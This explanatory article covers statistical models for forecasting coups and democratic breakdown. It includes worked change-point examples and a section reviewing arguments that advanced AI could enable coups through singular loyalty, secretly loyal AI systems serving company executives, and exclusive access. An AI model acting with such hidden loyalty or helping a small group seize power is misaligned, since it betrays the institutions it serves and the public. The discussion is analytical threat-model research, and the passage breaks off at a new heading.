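# Structural-break and regime-switching models of coup and democratic-breakdown risk during the transition to advanced AI

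## Political hazards and why advanced AI might change them

Structural-break and regime-switching models are statistical models of processes whose rules change over time. A structural-break model allows for a lasting change at a date the analyst has to estimate. A regime-switching model allows the process to move back and forth between hidden conditions, such as low risk and high risk. In forecasting coups and democratic breakdowns, both are alternatives to the simpler practice of projecting the average rate of past events forward. The choice matters for the coming decades because several researchers argue that advanced AI will change how people seize power. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to a political break caused by AI, so the subject combines the statistics of structural breaks with quantitative political science and a young literature on AI-enabled coups.

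### Coups, takeovers and breakdowns

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne keep a widely used count of coups. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), they define a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne exclude rumours and foiled plots, partly because governments have reason to invent them. They checked 1,259 alleged coups from fourteen earlier datasets and rejected 809, most often because they could not confirm that the event had happened, nobody had openly challenged the executive, or the earlier source had mistaken a rebel offensive for a coup.

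They also removed 52 self-coups (autogolpes), in which leaders already in office seized powers that the constitution denied them. A self-coup is an incumbent takeover if the leader was elected and democracy ends as a result, and forecasters who want to include these takeovers need another source of data. The coup count is also still changing. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to come. The data are therefore least settled for the most recent years, where any effect of AI would first appear.

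Researchers study gradual change using Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which scores countries each year on an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1. In *Episodes of regime transformation* (2023), Maerz, Edgell and colleagues used the index to find 680 episodes of sustained change, upward or downward, between 1900 and 2019. An episode starts when the index changes by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts if the total change reaches at least 0.10. A downward episode is an autocratization, a substantial decline in a country's level of democracy whether or not democracy ends. Democratic breakdown is a narrower term for a democracy's change into an autocracy, by coup, incumbent takeover or another route. Maerz and colleagues record a breakdown when a country drops below a minimum standard of democracy and then abolishes multiparty elections, holds a first election under authoritarian conditions,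 or stays below the standard for long enough. Only 32 per cent of all episodes, upward and downward, ended in a change between autocracy and democracy, so a count of breakdowns leaves out much of the change in countries' levels of democracy.

### From a yearly hazard to a probability

A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time among cases where it can still occur. For political events the unit is usually the country-year, one country over one year. A country that is already an autocracy drops out of the count for democratic breakdown until it becomes a democracy again. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the probability of at least one event over *T* years is

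P = 1 − exp(−hT).

The formula comes from cutting the *T* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval without an event is about 1 − *hT*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − *hT*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches exp(−*hT*) as the intervals shrink. With an invented hazard of 0.01, or one breakdown per hundred country-years, the probability of at least one breakdown over 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.3), about 26 per cent.

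Such a rate comes from a data-generating process, which is the mechanism, with its parameters, that produces the observed events. The process is stationary if its rules and parameters do not change over time. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters, and the change-point is the date it occurs. A stationary process can still produce different risks in different places. If poor countries have more coups than rich ones, and the link between income and coups holds steady, then a fall in coups because countries grew richer is not a structural break. Suppose a break triples the hazard in the earlier example to 0.03 after ten years. The exponent becomes 0.01 × 10 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.7, and the 30-year probability is about 50 per cent. A forecaster who measured the rate perfectly in the first decade and carried it forward would have understated the risk by almost half.

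### The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

People who seized power in the past needed many others to go along with them. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each wants to end up on the winning side. Plotters succeed by convincing the whole army that the matter is already settled, which is why they capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can therefore prevail even when most of the rest would have preferred the old government. In a mature democracy, plotters are at a disadvantage because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. An elected leader who wants to rule alone also needs cooperation, and must gradually replace or win over judges, legislators and officials, as happened in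 Venezuela.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need. The argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can do physical work through robots. The paper identifies three dangers.

Singular loyalty means that the AI systems that replace soldiers or officials obey one person. Human staff can refuse an unlawful order, and the fear that they will refuse has restrained leaders throughout history. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for obedient systems. War, or the threat of it, would probably cut short the checks made before these systems are deployed.

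A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually serves someone else. The authors think executives at leading AI companies are the most likely to benefit, because AI may take over the work of building further AI and leave few employees who could notice. They also conceded in April 2025 that anyone who tried to build a secret loyalty into a prominent system at that time would find it very hard to avoid detection.

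Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials have far stronger AI than everyone else and use it to gain power. This path does not require any AI in the army, but it does require unequal AI capabilities. The authors accept that rival groups could keep one another in check if everybody had the same capabilities.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies use internally, contrasts the many conspirators of a traditional coup with the small group that an AI-enabled one would need. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies and non-state groups to the possible perpetrators, and a forum essay, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, treats Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as a step towards smaller coalitions. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these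 works reason from how past coups worked, without an AI-enabled case to examine, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

### Which parameters could move

In statistical terms the argument is a claim about parameters. The hazard of a successful coup is the product of two of them,

h = λ × p,

where λ is the rate of attempts per country-year and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With an invented λ of 0.02 and a *p* of 0.5, the hazard is 0.01. If AI doubled the rate of attempts and raised the chance of success to 0.75, the hazard would reach 0.03, the same threefold rise as in the earlier example.

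Attempts could become more frequent because plotters would need to recruit and trust fewer people. According to the Forethought paper, leaders might also contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so the attempt rate λ would depend on the chance of success *p*. Better odds would tempt more people to try, including some who were poorly placed to succeed. The observed share of successes could then stay flat while the number of successful coups rose, and a researcher who looked for a break only in the success rate might miss the change.

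The set of people able to attempt a seizure of power would also change. Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as likely perpetrators. Only the military officials fit squarely within Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. A head of state's power grab is a self-coup, which they exclude, and the chief executive of a private company is not part of the state apparatus. The coup count could therefore omit an AI-enabled seizure of power.

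The remaining parameter is whether a seizure of power can be reversed. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after widespread discontent, and suggests that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation the Ghanaian officers lacked. Suppose democracies become autocracies at a constant yearly rate *h*, and autocracies return to democracy at a constant yearly rate *r*. In the long run, a country then spends a share h/(h + r) of its time under autocracy. With invented values of 0.01 for *h* and 0.04 for *r*, that share is 20 per cent. Tripling *h* raises it to 43 per cent, while leaving *h* alone and cutting *r* to a tenth raises it to 71 per cent. Coup counts don't measure *r*, because the seven-day rule counts a coup as successful even if the junta falls after a month.

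Whether advanced AI raises or lowers the risk of democratic breakdown depends on how the breakdown would happen. Suppose a country automates its forces and trains the systems to obey the head of state. Generals who wanted to overthrow that leader would have no troops to command, so the hazard of a military coup would fall. But an elected leader determined to stay in office would no longer have to fear that the army might refuse orders. Automation would thus remove a check described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence over institutions. A government today cannot antagonise its security forces too far, or do too much harm to the population they come from, because those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

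Davidson says in the AXRP interview that the first effect of AI is a higher risk of executive takeover. He thinks executive takeover is already the greater threat to mature democracies, and cites Hungary. The table shows what the hypothesis implies for a country whose automated forces obey its leader, and for a seizure of power from outside the government. If those forces obeyed senior commanders instead, the entries for a military coup would reverse.

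| Parameter | Military coup against the leader | Incumbent takeover by the leader | Seizure by heads of an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of attempts | Falls | Rises | Rises from near zero |
| Chance of success | Falls | Rises | Rises if rivals lack comparable AI |
| Who is able to attempt | Fewer commanders | The same leader, with fewer helpers | A new group |
| Chance of reversal | Little change, unless the plotters gain the systems | Falls | Falls |

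The total hazard of democratic breakdown is the sum of the hazards of its separate routes, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. If the coup hazard in a democracy fell from 0.006 to 0.002 while the takeover hazard rose from 0.004 to 0.008, the total would stay at 0.01. A researcher who pooled the two would find no break, although both had changed.

### Sharp break, slow drift or no change

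Many scholars doubt that the hazard will jump. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them as separate steps, and expect the large effects to take decades. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about fifty uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that faster progress in capabilities would not change their forecast, because the limits are outside the technology.

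Errors in an army can do great harm, so on this view armies would replace soldiers slowly, and courts and legislatures would have time to respond. Forethought's reply is that military competition will push governments into rushed deployment. The adoption of office software or hospital algorithms is a poor guide to how armies will behave under that pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their own argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption would therefore hold back singular loyalty, and secret loyalty in armies and ministries, because both depend on institutions installing the systems, but it offers much less protection against a small group with exclusive access.

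Against that group, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defenders having AI too. Their example is software that finds security flaws, which has outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download it, and defenders gained because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. The analogy fits an outside attacker best, because in an incumbent takeover the person attacking the constitution has the deepest access to the state's systems. On exclusivity, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the strongest ones by a few months at most. Davidson and his co-authors think a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. Much of the disagreement about *p* is about how large an advantage that lead would give.

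Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise a different objection in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that better AI prediction cannot free an autocrat from error, because real opponents are rare. If ten people in a million are threats, a system that is 99 per cent accurate will still flag about 10,000 innocent people. Flagging fewer people misses more opponents, flagging more breeds resentment, and people learn to evade the system either way. They write that street cameras in Iran did not stop millions from protesting in January 2026, and that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias.

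This is good evidence against the idea that surveillance alone makes rule permanent. It does not refute the Forethought hypothesis, which is mainly about who carries out the orders. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) stresses that rulers still depend on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. Both sides agree that human enforcers constrain rulers now, but they disagree about whether machines will replace those enforcers.

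The effect may also vary by country. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, find no decisive gain for established autocracies and note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising. They see more danger in countries already sliding towards autocracy, whose governments can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build. Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, point to a correlation between AI deployment and lower social unrest, which seems at odds with the rise in recorded dissent in China. The correlation could also arise because governments facing less unrest have more money for AI. If Carrozza and colleagues are right, a model with one worldwide change-point would average over countries whose hazards changed at different times or not at all.

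Some writers expect no clear net effect. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts compares AI with social media, which helped protesters to organise and governments to repress them, depending on who used it better. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are sceptical of claims that AI will sweep away existing institutions. If either view is right, the historical rate of coups and democratic breakdowns might remain a fair guide.

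Others expect harm without any sudden event. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes protest and revolt becoming less effective as security services automate. *Tearing at the Seams*, a paper on automation and democracy, argues that AI could undermine the conditions under which modern democracies spread and so speed up a decline that is already visible. There may also be no technical threshold. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across political regimes, found that the features that help authoritarian control, such as mass data integration and weak oversight, do not depend on advanced or highly accurate AI. In the notation above, the hazard would rise a little every year. A hazard that began at 0.01 and grew by 5 per cent annually would triple in 22 to 23 years without a change-point in any year.

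## Carrying the historical rate forward

Forecasters who expect no break, or who see no way to estimate its size, usually assume that the causes of past breakdowns will operate as before. This method is called stable extrapolation. A forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question, and counts the events in it and the country-years in which they could have occurred. Dividing events by country-years gives a hazard, *h*, and the probability of at least one event in the next *T* years is *P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

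In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) count 28 breakdowns of electoral democracies between 2000 and 2019. If about 115 countries were democracies in a typical year, those two decades contain some 2,300 country-years, and the annual hazard is 28/2,300, or 1.2 per cent. If that rate continues, an average democracy has an 11 to 12 per cent chance of breaking down within ten years.

### A country where nothing has happened yet

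Dividing the number of past breakdowns by the number of years observed fails for the countries that readers of AI forecasts tend to ask about. For a democracy that has gone 80 years without a breakdown, it gives a risk of zero. That cannot be the right forecast, because every country that lost its democracy for the first time had a historical rate of zero the year before.

Bayesian statisticians avoid this problem by starting from a prior, a statement of which rates are plausible before any events are counted. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for people with no particular view about the rate, in effect adds half an event to the count, so the estimate becomes 0.5/80, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Laplace's rule of succession, an older convention, gives 1/(80 + 2), or about 1.2 per cent. With no events in the data, the choice of convention alone can double the estimate.

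At a yearly hazard of *h*, the probability of no event in 80 years is exp(−80*h*). This falls to 0.05 when *h* is 3.0/80, or 3.75 per cent a year, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard. By the rule of three, the bound after *n* years without an event is about 3/*n*. Over the next ten years, the Jeffreys estimate implies a risk of about 6 per cent and the upper bound a risk of about 31 per cent, and the 80-year record is compatible with both. The country would need 3,000 years without an event to bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent a year.

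Forecasters therefore use data from other countries, and their estimate depends on which countries they include. The table applies the Jeffreys prior to three reference classes that all contain the same 80-year-old democracy. The figure for older democracies comes from a Skeptonomics blog post, *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, which found no reversals in 1,076 country-years among democracies at least 50 years old.

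| Reference class | Breakdowns and country-years | Yearly hazard | Ten-year probability | Upper bound on ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's own record | 0 in 80 | 0.6% | 6% | 31% |
| All democracies, 2000–2019 | 28 in about 2,300 | 1.2% | 12% | 15% |
| Democracies at least 50 years old | 0 in 1,076 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3% |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 25, and no formula can determine which one to use. The class of all democracies gives the narrowest range, but it is a poor match for an old, rich country because most breakdowns happen in young, poor ones. The class of older democracies is a better match, but its 1,076 years of data amount to fewer than 1,076 independent observations. They come from only 25 countries, a recession can hit many of those countries at once, and one president can affect the risk for several years running. Counting each country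 as a single observation raises the estimate to 3.7 per cent a year. The blog post treats that as too cautious and settles on a range of 0.2 to 1 per cent.

### Adjusting for income and experience

A survival model avoids having to pick one class. It uses every democracy on record and lets the hazard depend on covariates, the measured characteristics of each country:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

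where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard, the *x*s are the covariates and the βs are their effects. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, fits such a model with a Weibull baseline, which can rise or fall smoothly over time but cannot jump. He repeats the exercise with several indices of democracy, including V-Dem and Polity, an index that runs from −10 to +10 and counts a country as a democracy from 6 upwards.

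Treisman's Polity model covers 3,656 country-years. Its income estimate implies that doubling income per head multiplies the hazard of breakdown by about 0.65. Each extra percentage point of economic growth multiplies the hazard by 0.92, and a past breakdown multiplies it by more than 4. Long experience of democracy is associated with a much lower hazard. Treisman presents these as correlations useful for forecasting and does not claim to have established causation.

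For a country with the income and political history of the United States, the model gives a yearly hazard of 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, with Polity data and 0.0007 with V-Dem data. The hazard is 0.006 with data from Freedom House, which rates countries as free, partly free or not free, and 0.0000002 with the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which records whether countries hold competitive elections. Over ten years, the Polity figure amounts to 0.4 per cent and the Freedom House figure to about 6 per cent. The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. For example, a country can lose its "free" rating while still holding competitive elections.

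Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously and uses them mainly for comparison. On the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 looked the safest, with a hazard of 0.0021, about five times the American figure. For the United States to reach Chile's level of risk, its economy would have to shrink by about 62 per cent in a year.

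In 2020, Polity's own coders lowered the United States to 5, below the threshold for a democracy. Treisman rejects the coding as inconsistent with Polity's past practice, and he has a good case, since it rated the constraints on the American president as weaker than those on Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. But if the coders were right, an event with a predicted yearly probability of 1 in 2,500 happened two years after the forecast. When the predicted hazard is this low, one disputed coding decision matters more than decades of data without a breakdown.

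*The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (Przeworski 2021) gives an even smaller estimate. It uses income and the number of past peaceful transfers of power between parties to put the chance of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 at around one in a billion. The raw counts don't support that precision. Democracies with incomes above Argentina's in 1976 had one collapse, Thailand's in 2014, in about 1,300 years, or roughly 1 in 1,300 per year. None of the 18 electoral spells with more than six peaceful handovers ended in breakdown, but zero out of 18 is compatible with a risk as high as 15 per cent per spell. Most of the gap between these rates and one in a billion comes from the shape of the curve that the model fits to the data, in a region with no failures to check it against.

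### Mixtures of safe and fragile democracies

The survival models discussed so far treat every democracy as at some risk of breakdown. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) instead uses a split-population model, which divides democracies into a consolidated group that will not revert to authoritarianism and a group that remains at risk. Nobody can directly observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, since it may have survived by luck rather than because it had consolidated.

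If π is the share of immune democracies and S(t) is the probability that an at-risk democracy lasts *t* years, the share of all democracies still standing after *t* years is

π + (1 − π) × S(t).

A democracy that fails must have been at risk, so its failure helps to estimate how soon at-risk democracies fail. One that survives could be either at risk or immune, and immunity becomes more probable the longer it lasts. Covariates can separately affect whether a democracy is at risk and when an at-risk democracy fails. Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of preceding autocracy affect whether a democracy consolidates, but that only recessions affect how soon an unconsolidated democracy fails.

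Svolik also concluded that many existing democracies were consolidated, and that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early reversals and overestimated the risk of late ones. Averaging fragile and consolidated democracies together understates the risk to fragile ones in their early years and overstates the risk to consolidated ones later.

The mixture also creates an illusion of change. Suppose half of all new democracies are immune and the other half face a constant 5 per cent hazard. Across the whole group, the hazard starts at 2.5 per cent. By year 14 half of the fragile ones have gone, so only a third of the survivors are at risk and the group's hazard is 1.7 per cent. By year 56 it is 0.3 per cent. A researcher might conclude that democracies grow stronger with age, though no country in the example ever changed. (In 2015 Svolik came back to the effect of age with a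 change-point model.)

The same thing can happen from one calendar year to the next. If 5 of 50 democracies are fragile, again with a 5 per cent hazard, the worldwide rate is 0.5 per cent. If 50 new democracies then appear, half of them fragile, the rate rises to 1.5 per cent. A structural break produced the same threefold rise in the earlier example, but there is no break here. Anyone who sees breakdowns increase in the AI era would first have to check whether the mix of democracies had shifted.

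The mix of democracies has shifted before. Median income among Polity democracies fell from around $20,000 in 1981 to under $10,000 in 1994, as many poorer countries democratised. Treisman tested whether this shift could explain later breakdowns. He fitted models to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity (a government's ability to administer its territory), then predicted the number of failures from 2000 to 2018. He predicted 22 failures with Polity data (22 occurred), 24 with Freedom House data (22 occurred) and 30 with the Lexical Index (31 occurred).

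V-Dem was the exception, with 19 failures predicted and 40 observed. Treisman could raise the V-Dem prediction to 46 by adding growth and measures of democratic fragility, but the same additions made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many failures. Three accurate predictions out of four are good evidence that the process was fairly stable across the turn of the century. The V-Dem result is one reason for doubt, and another is the suspicion, mentioned in *Global Challenges to Democracy*, that country raters' standards drift over time.

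### The case for extrapolating

That test is the best argument for the method. A forecaster in 1999 who ignored every theory about the new century and carried forward the effects of income and state capacity would have done well on three indices. More elaborate methods do not obviously do better. Treisman compared a forecast based on his handful of covariates with a machine-learning forecast by Morgan and colleagues that used about 450. Each produced lists of the 20 electoral and 20 liberal democracies most at risk in 2019–20. Treisman's lists included eight of the eleven countries that V-Dem recorded as falling out of those categories, and the machine-learning lists included six.

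Extrapolating from the historical rate also keeps forecasters from giving vivid cases too much weight. Commentators who fear for democracy cite Weimar Germany or Allende's Chile, and they rarely mention the countries where similar fears proved wrong. Brownlee and Miao found that between 2000 and 2019, 22 countries had at least one substantial decline in the quality of their democracy without breaking down, while 20 of the 28 breakdowns happened without such a decline beforehand. A forecaster who treated every decline as the start of a collapse would have raised many false alarms and still missed most of the breakdowns.

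The argument extends to AI. Treisman's Polity data go back to the nineteenth century, so a long-run rate already averages over the arrival of the telegraph, radio, television and the internet, each of which changed how rulers and plotters worked. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why its effect will fall outside the range of those earlier effects, and by how much.

### What has to stay the same

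Extrapolation works if the future case belongs to the reference class and the covariates keep the effects they had before. The past century gives some reason for caution. Using data on 5,563 country-years from 1920 to 2019, Brownlee and Miao find that the yearly risk of breakdown was 2 percentage points higher between the world wars than later, after controlling for income. A forecaster in 1939 who carried the recent rate forward would have greatly overestimated the risk in the decades after 1945.

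A steady total can also hide changes in its parts. In the same data, the yearly risk of a military coup against a democracy fell by 0.9 percentage points after 2000, while the risk of executive takeover rose by 0.6, so the total barely moved. Extrapolating the total would have worked well, but a forecaster who tracked only coups would have missed the growing risk of executive takeover.

Przeworski describes two ways in which the method can fail without any sign of a problem in the old data. An effect may hold only within a certain range and then change abruptly, like a climate that regulates itself until it passes a tipping point. Or the model may leave out a factor that made no difference under past conditions but becomes decisive under new ones. He suggests political polarisation as that factor. His model put the chance of American democracy dying at 1 in 1.8 million country-years, but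 he wrote in his diary that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening (Przeworski, 2025).

The low estimates for rich countries depend more on income than on any other covariate. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman notes that American income per head, at $89,678, is about two and a half times the level above which democracies have historically survived. He still expects wealth to protect the country, but cautions that researchers do not know why it does and cannot count on the link lasting. One common explanation is that educated, well-connected citizens are hard to control and can resist a power grab. If Forethought is right that AI would let a ruler govern without the cooperation of such people, income could lose some of its protective effect, perhaps first in the rich countries that automate earliest.

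Treisman's equation would give the opposite result. Suppose transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the state about as much as the industrial revolution did, doubled a country's income. With everything else held fixed, the estimated hazard would fall by about a third. Ten extra percentage points of annual growth would cut it by more than half. A forecaster who used those figures in the model would conclude that AI had made democracy safer, because the model has no covariate for who controls the AI.

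## Estimating when a rate changed

Treisman's equation gives income and growth the same effects in every year. A change-point model instead lets a rate, or the effect of a covariate, take one value up to an unknown date and another afterwards. Hansen's *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001) lists tests for a break at an unknown date, and methods for estimating that date, among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

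The simplest version applies to yearly counts of events. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the number of events in year *t*, the model is

*y*<sub>t</sub> ~ Poisson(*a*) for *t* ≤ τ, and *y*<sub>t</sub> ~ Poisson(*b*) for *t* > τ.

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a year if they happen independently at a steady rate. At a rate of λ, the probability of exactly *y* events is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>y</sup>/*y*!. The analyst estimates the early rate *a*, the late rate *b* and the change-point τ. The model is a one-way case of the switching models described later, because the rate changes once and never changes back.

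### A worked series

Suppose a researcher counts 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 9, 11, 8, 10 and 12 events in ten successive years. The researcher tries each possible break date in turn, and for each one, the values of *a* and *b* that make the data most probable are the average yearly counts before and after the break. A break after year 5 gives 24 events in the first five years and 50 in the last five, so *a* is 4.8 and *b* is 10. With no break, the best single rate is 74/10, or 7.4.

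The next step is to compare the two explanations. Most of the terms in the Poisson formula cancel, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

24 ln 4.8 + 50 ln 10 − 74 ln 7.4 ≈ 4.666.

The data are therefore about 106 (e<sup>4.666</sup>) times as probable with a break after year 5 as with a constant rate. The same calculation for every other date gives the following results.

| Break after year | Rate before | Rate after | Likelihood ratio against no break | Likelihood relative to the best date |
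|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 15 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 106 | 1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 35 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0.04 |

Year 5 is the best estimate, but year 6 is a third as likely, which is too likely to rule out. If the break came after year 5, the rate rose by an estimated factor of 2.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.4. That interval treats the date as known, which does little harm in a long series with a clear break but can mislead in a series of only ten years.

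The count can also change when the hazard does not. If there were 96 democracies in each of the first five years and 200 in each of the last five, the yearly hazard would be 5 per cent throughout. To estimate a break in the hazard, the researcher replaces the number of years before and after each date with the number of country-years at risk.

### Why searching exaggerates the evidence

A rate change at any date in the table fits the data better than a constant rate. This would be true of almost any series, because two adjustable rates can always fit at least as well as one. A researcher who tries nine dates and reports the best also has nine chances to find an apparent change by luck.

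The usual test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here 9.33. If the researcher had named year 5 before seeing the data, any value above 3.84 (a likelihood ratio of only about 7) would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the thresholds for a researcher who searched the data for the year of the change: 8.68 (a likelihood ratio of about 77) if the search leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of the series, 9.11 (about 95) if it leaves out 10 per cent at each end, and 9.71 (about 128) if it leaves out 5 per cent. The statistic for the invented series exceeds the first two thresholds but not the third.

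Andrews derived these thresholds for long series with many possible break dates. With only nine dates, a cruder correction is to multiply the probability for a single date by nine. If there were no break, the probability of a statistic as large as 9.33 at a date named in advance would be about 0.002, so the corrected probability is about 0.02. There is still evidence for a break, but it is much weaker than the ratio of 106 suggests.

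Simulation is often safer than either formula. In his lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested for a break in a model of American economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The standard thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then generated artificial datasets with no break in the relationship and ran the same search on each one. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the break was no longer significant. For event counts, a researcher can similarly scatter the same 74 events at random over ten years, thousands of times, and count how often the best date scores above 106.

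Testing only a date chosen in advance can be worse than searching for the date of a break. In *Online Appendix for Characterizing and assessing temporal heterogeneity*, a supplement to their 2021 article on change-points in the study of democracy, Hermansen, Knutsen and Nygård created artificial data for ten countries whose average democracy score rose from 0.35 to 0.40 in 1950. They applied the Chow test, which looks for a break at a date the researcher has already chosen. Any year from 1922 to 1958 would have given a significant result, so a researcher with a theory about 1925 would have found support for it even though the change came 25 years later.

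Bayesian statisticians use the prior to correct for the search over dates. Suppose an analyst considers all nine dates equally likely and gives each rate an exponential prior with a mean of 8 events a year. For each model, the analyst averages the likelihood over all the dates and rates that the prior allows, instead of comparing the best break with the best constant rate. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two averages, is about 4.2 in favour of a break. An analyst who started at even odds would end up 81 per cent confident that the rate had changed, and one who started at 10 per cent would reach only 32 per cent. If there was a break, the probability that it came after year 5 is 55 per cent, against 18 per cent for year 6 and 9 per cent for year 4. The analyst would have to list seven of the nine dates to be 95 per cent sure of including the right one.

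The choice of prior matters a great deal in a series this short. If the exponential prior has a mean of 80 instead of 8, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.0, which is no evidence for or against a break. A prior that vague spreads its probability over rates of 50 or 100 events a year, which fit badly, and this penalizes a model with two unknown rates twice, once for each rate. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor for a break in coup or breakdown rates should therefore show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

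### How many breaks

A series may contain several breaks, and each extra one improves the fit. A model with nine breaks in ten years would give every year its own rate, so it would fit the data perfectly but be useless for forecasting.

One solution is to test the whole series, split it at the estimated break if there is one, and then test each part again. Hansen points out that forecasters mainly need the most recent break, so they can keep testing the later part until no more breaks appear. Another solution is to fit separate models with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, and compare their average likelihoods. Averaging penalises unnecessary breaks for the same reason that it cut the ratio of 106 to a Bayes factor of 4.

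Both methods can go wrong if the counts are overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their mean. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal. Political violence often comes in clusters, because one conflict produces many attacks, and a cluster can look like a change in the rate under a Poisson model. The invented series varies less than a Poisson model assumes, and less than real data would. Its variance is 0.7 in the first half, where the mean is 4.8, and 2.5 in the second, where the mean is 10. If the variance were twice the mean, the test statistic of 9.33 would fall to roughly 4.7, well below all of Andrews's thresholds.

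A Bayesian model from 2018 accounts for overdispersion while estimating the number of breaks. It replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, whose variance is μ + μ²/ρ for a mean of μ. Smaller values of ρ allow more clustering, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as ρ grows. Each month or year belongs to a hidden state with its own μ and ρ. The prior, a hierarchical Dirichlet process, sets no fixed limit on the number of states but favours reusing existing ones. An extra weight on staying in the same state makes rapid switching between states with nearly identical rates less likely.

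The computer then draws thousands of histories that are consistent with the data and the prior. The probability of a break in a given month is the share of those histories in which the state changes that month. Adding up the monthly probabilities gives the expected number of breaks, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it in advance.

Such a model, fitted to monthly deaths and injuries from terrorism between 1970 and 2015, gives estimates that are fairly stable during the Cold War and unstable after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The estimates include lasting increases after June 2006, at the start of 2012 and in May 2013, but also breaks around single months with many casualties, such as September 2001. A forecaster would need to separate the two, since a structural break is by definition lasting. The breaks match known events, which is some reassurance, but terrorism involves so many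 events that a researcher could find a plausible cause for a break in almost any month. Priors of this kind also tend to produce too many breaks, and the extra weight on staying in the same regime only partly corrects that.

### Breaks in the study of democracy

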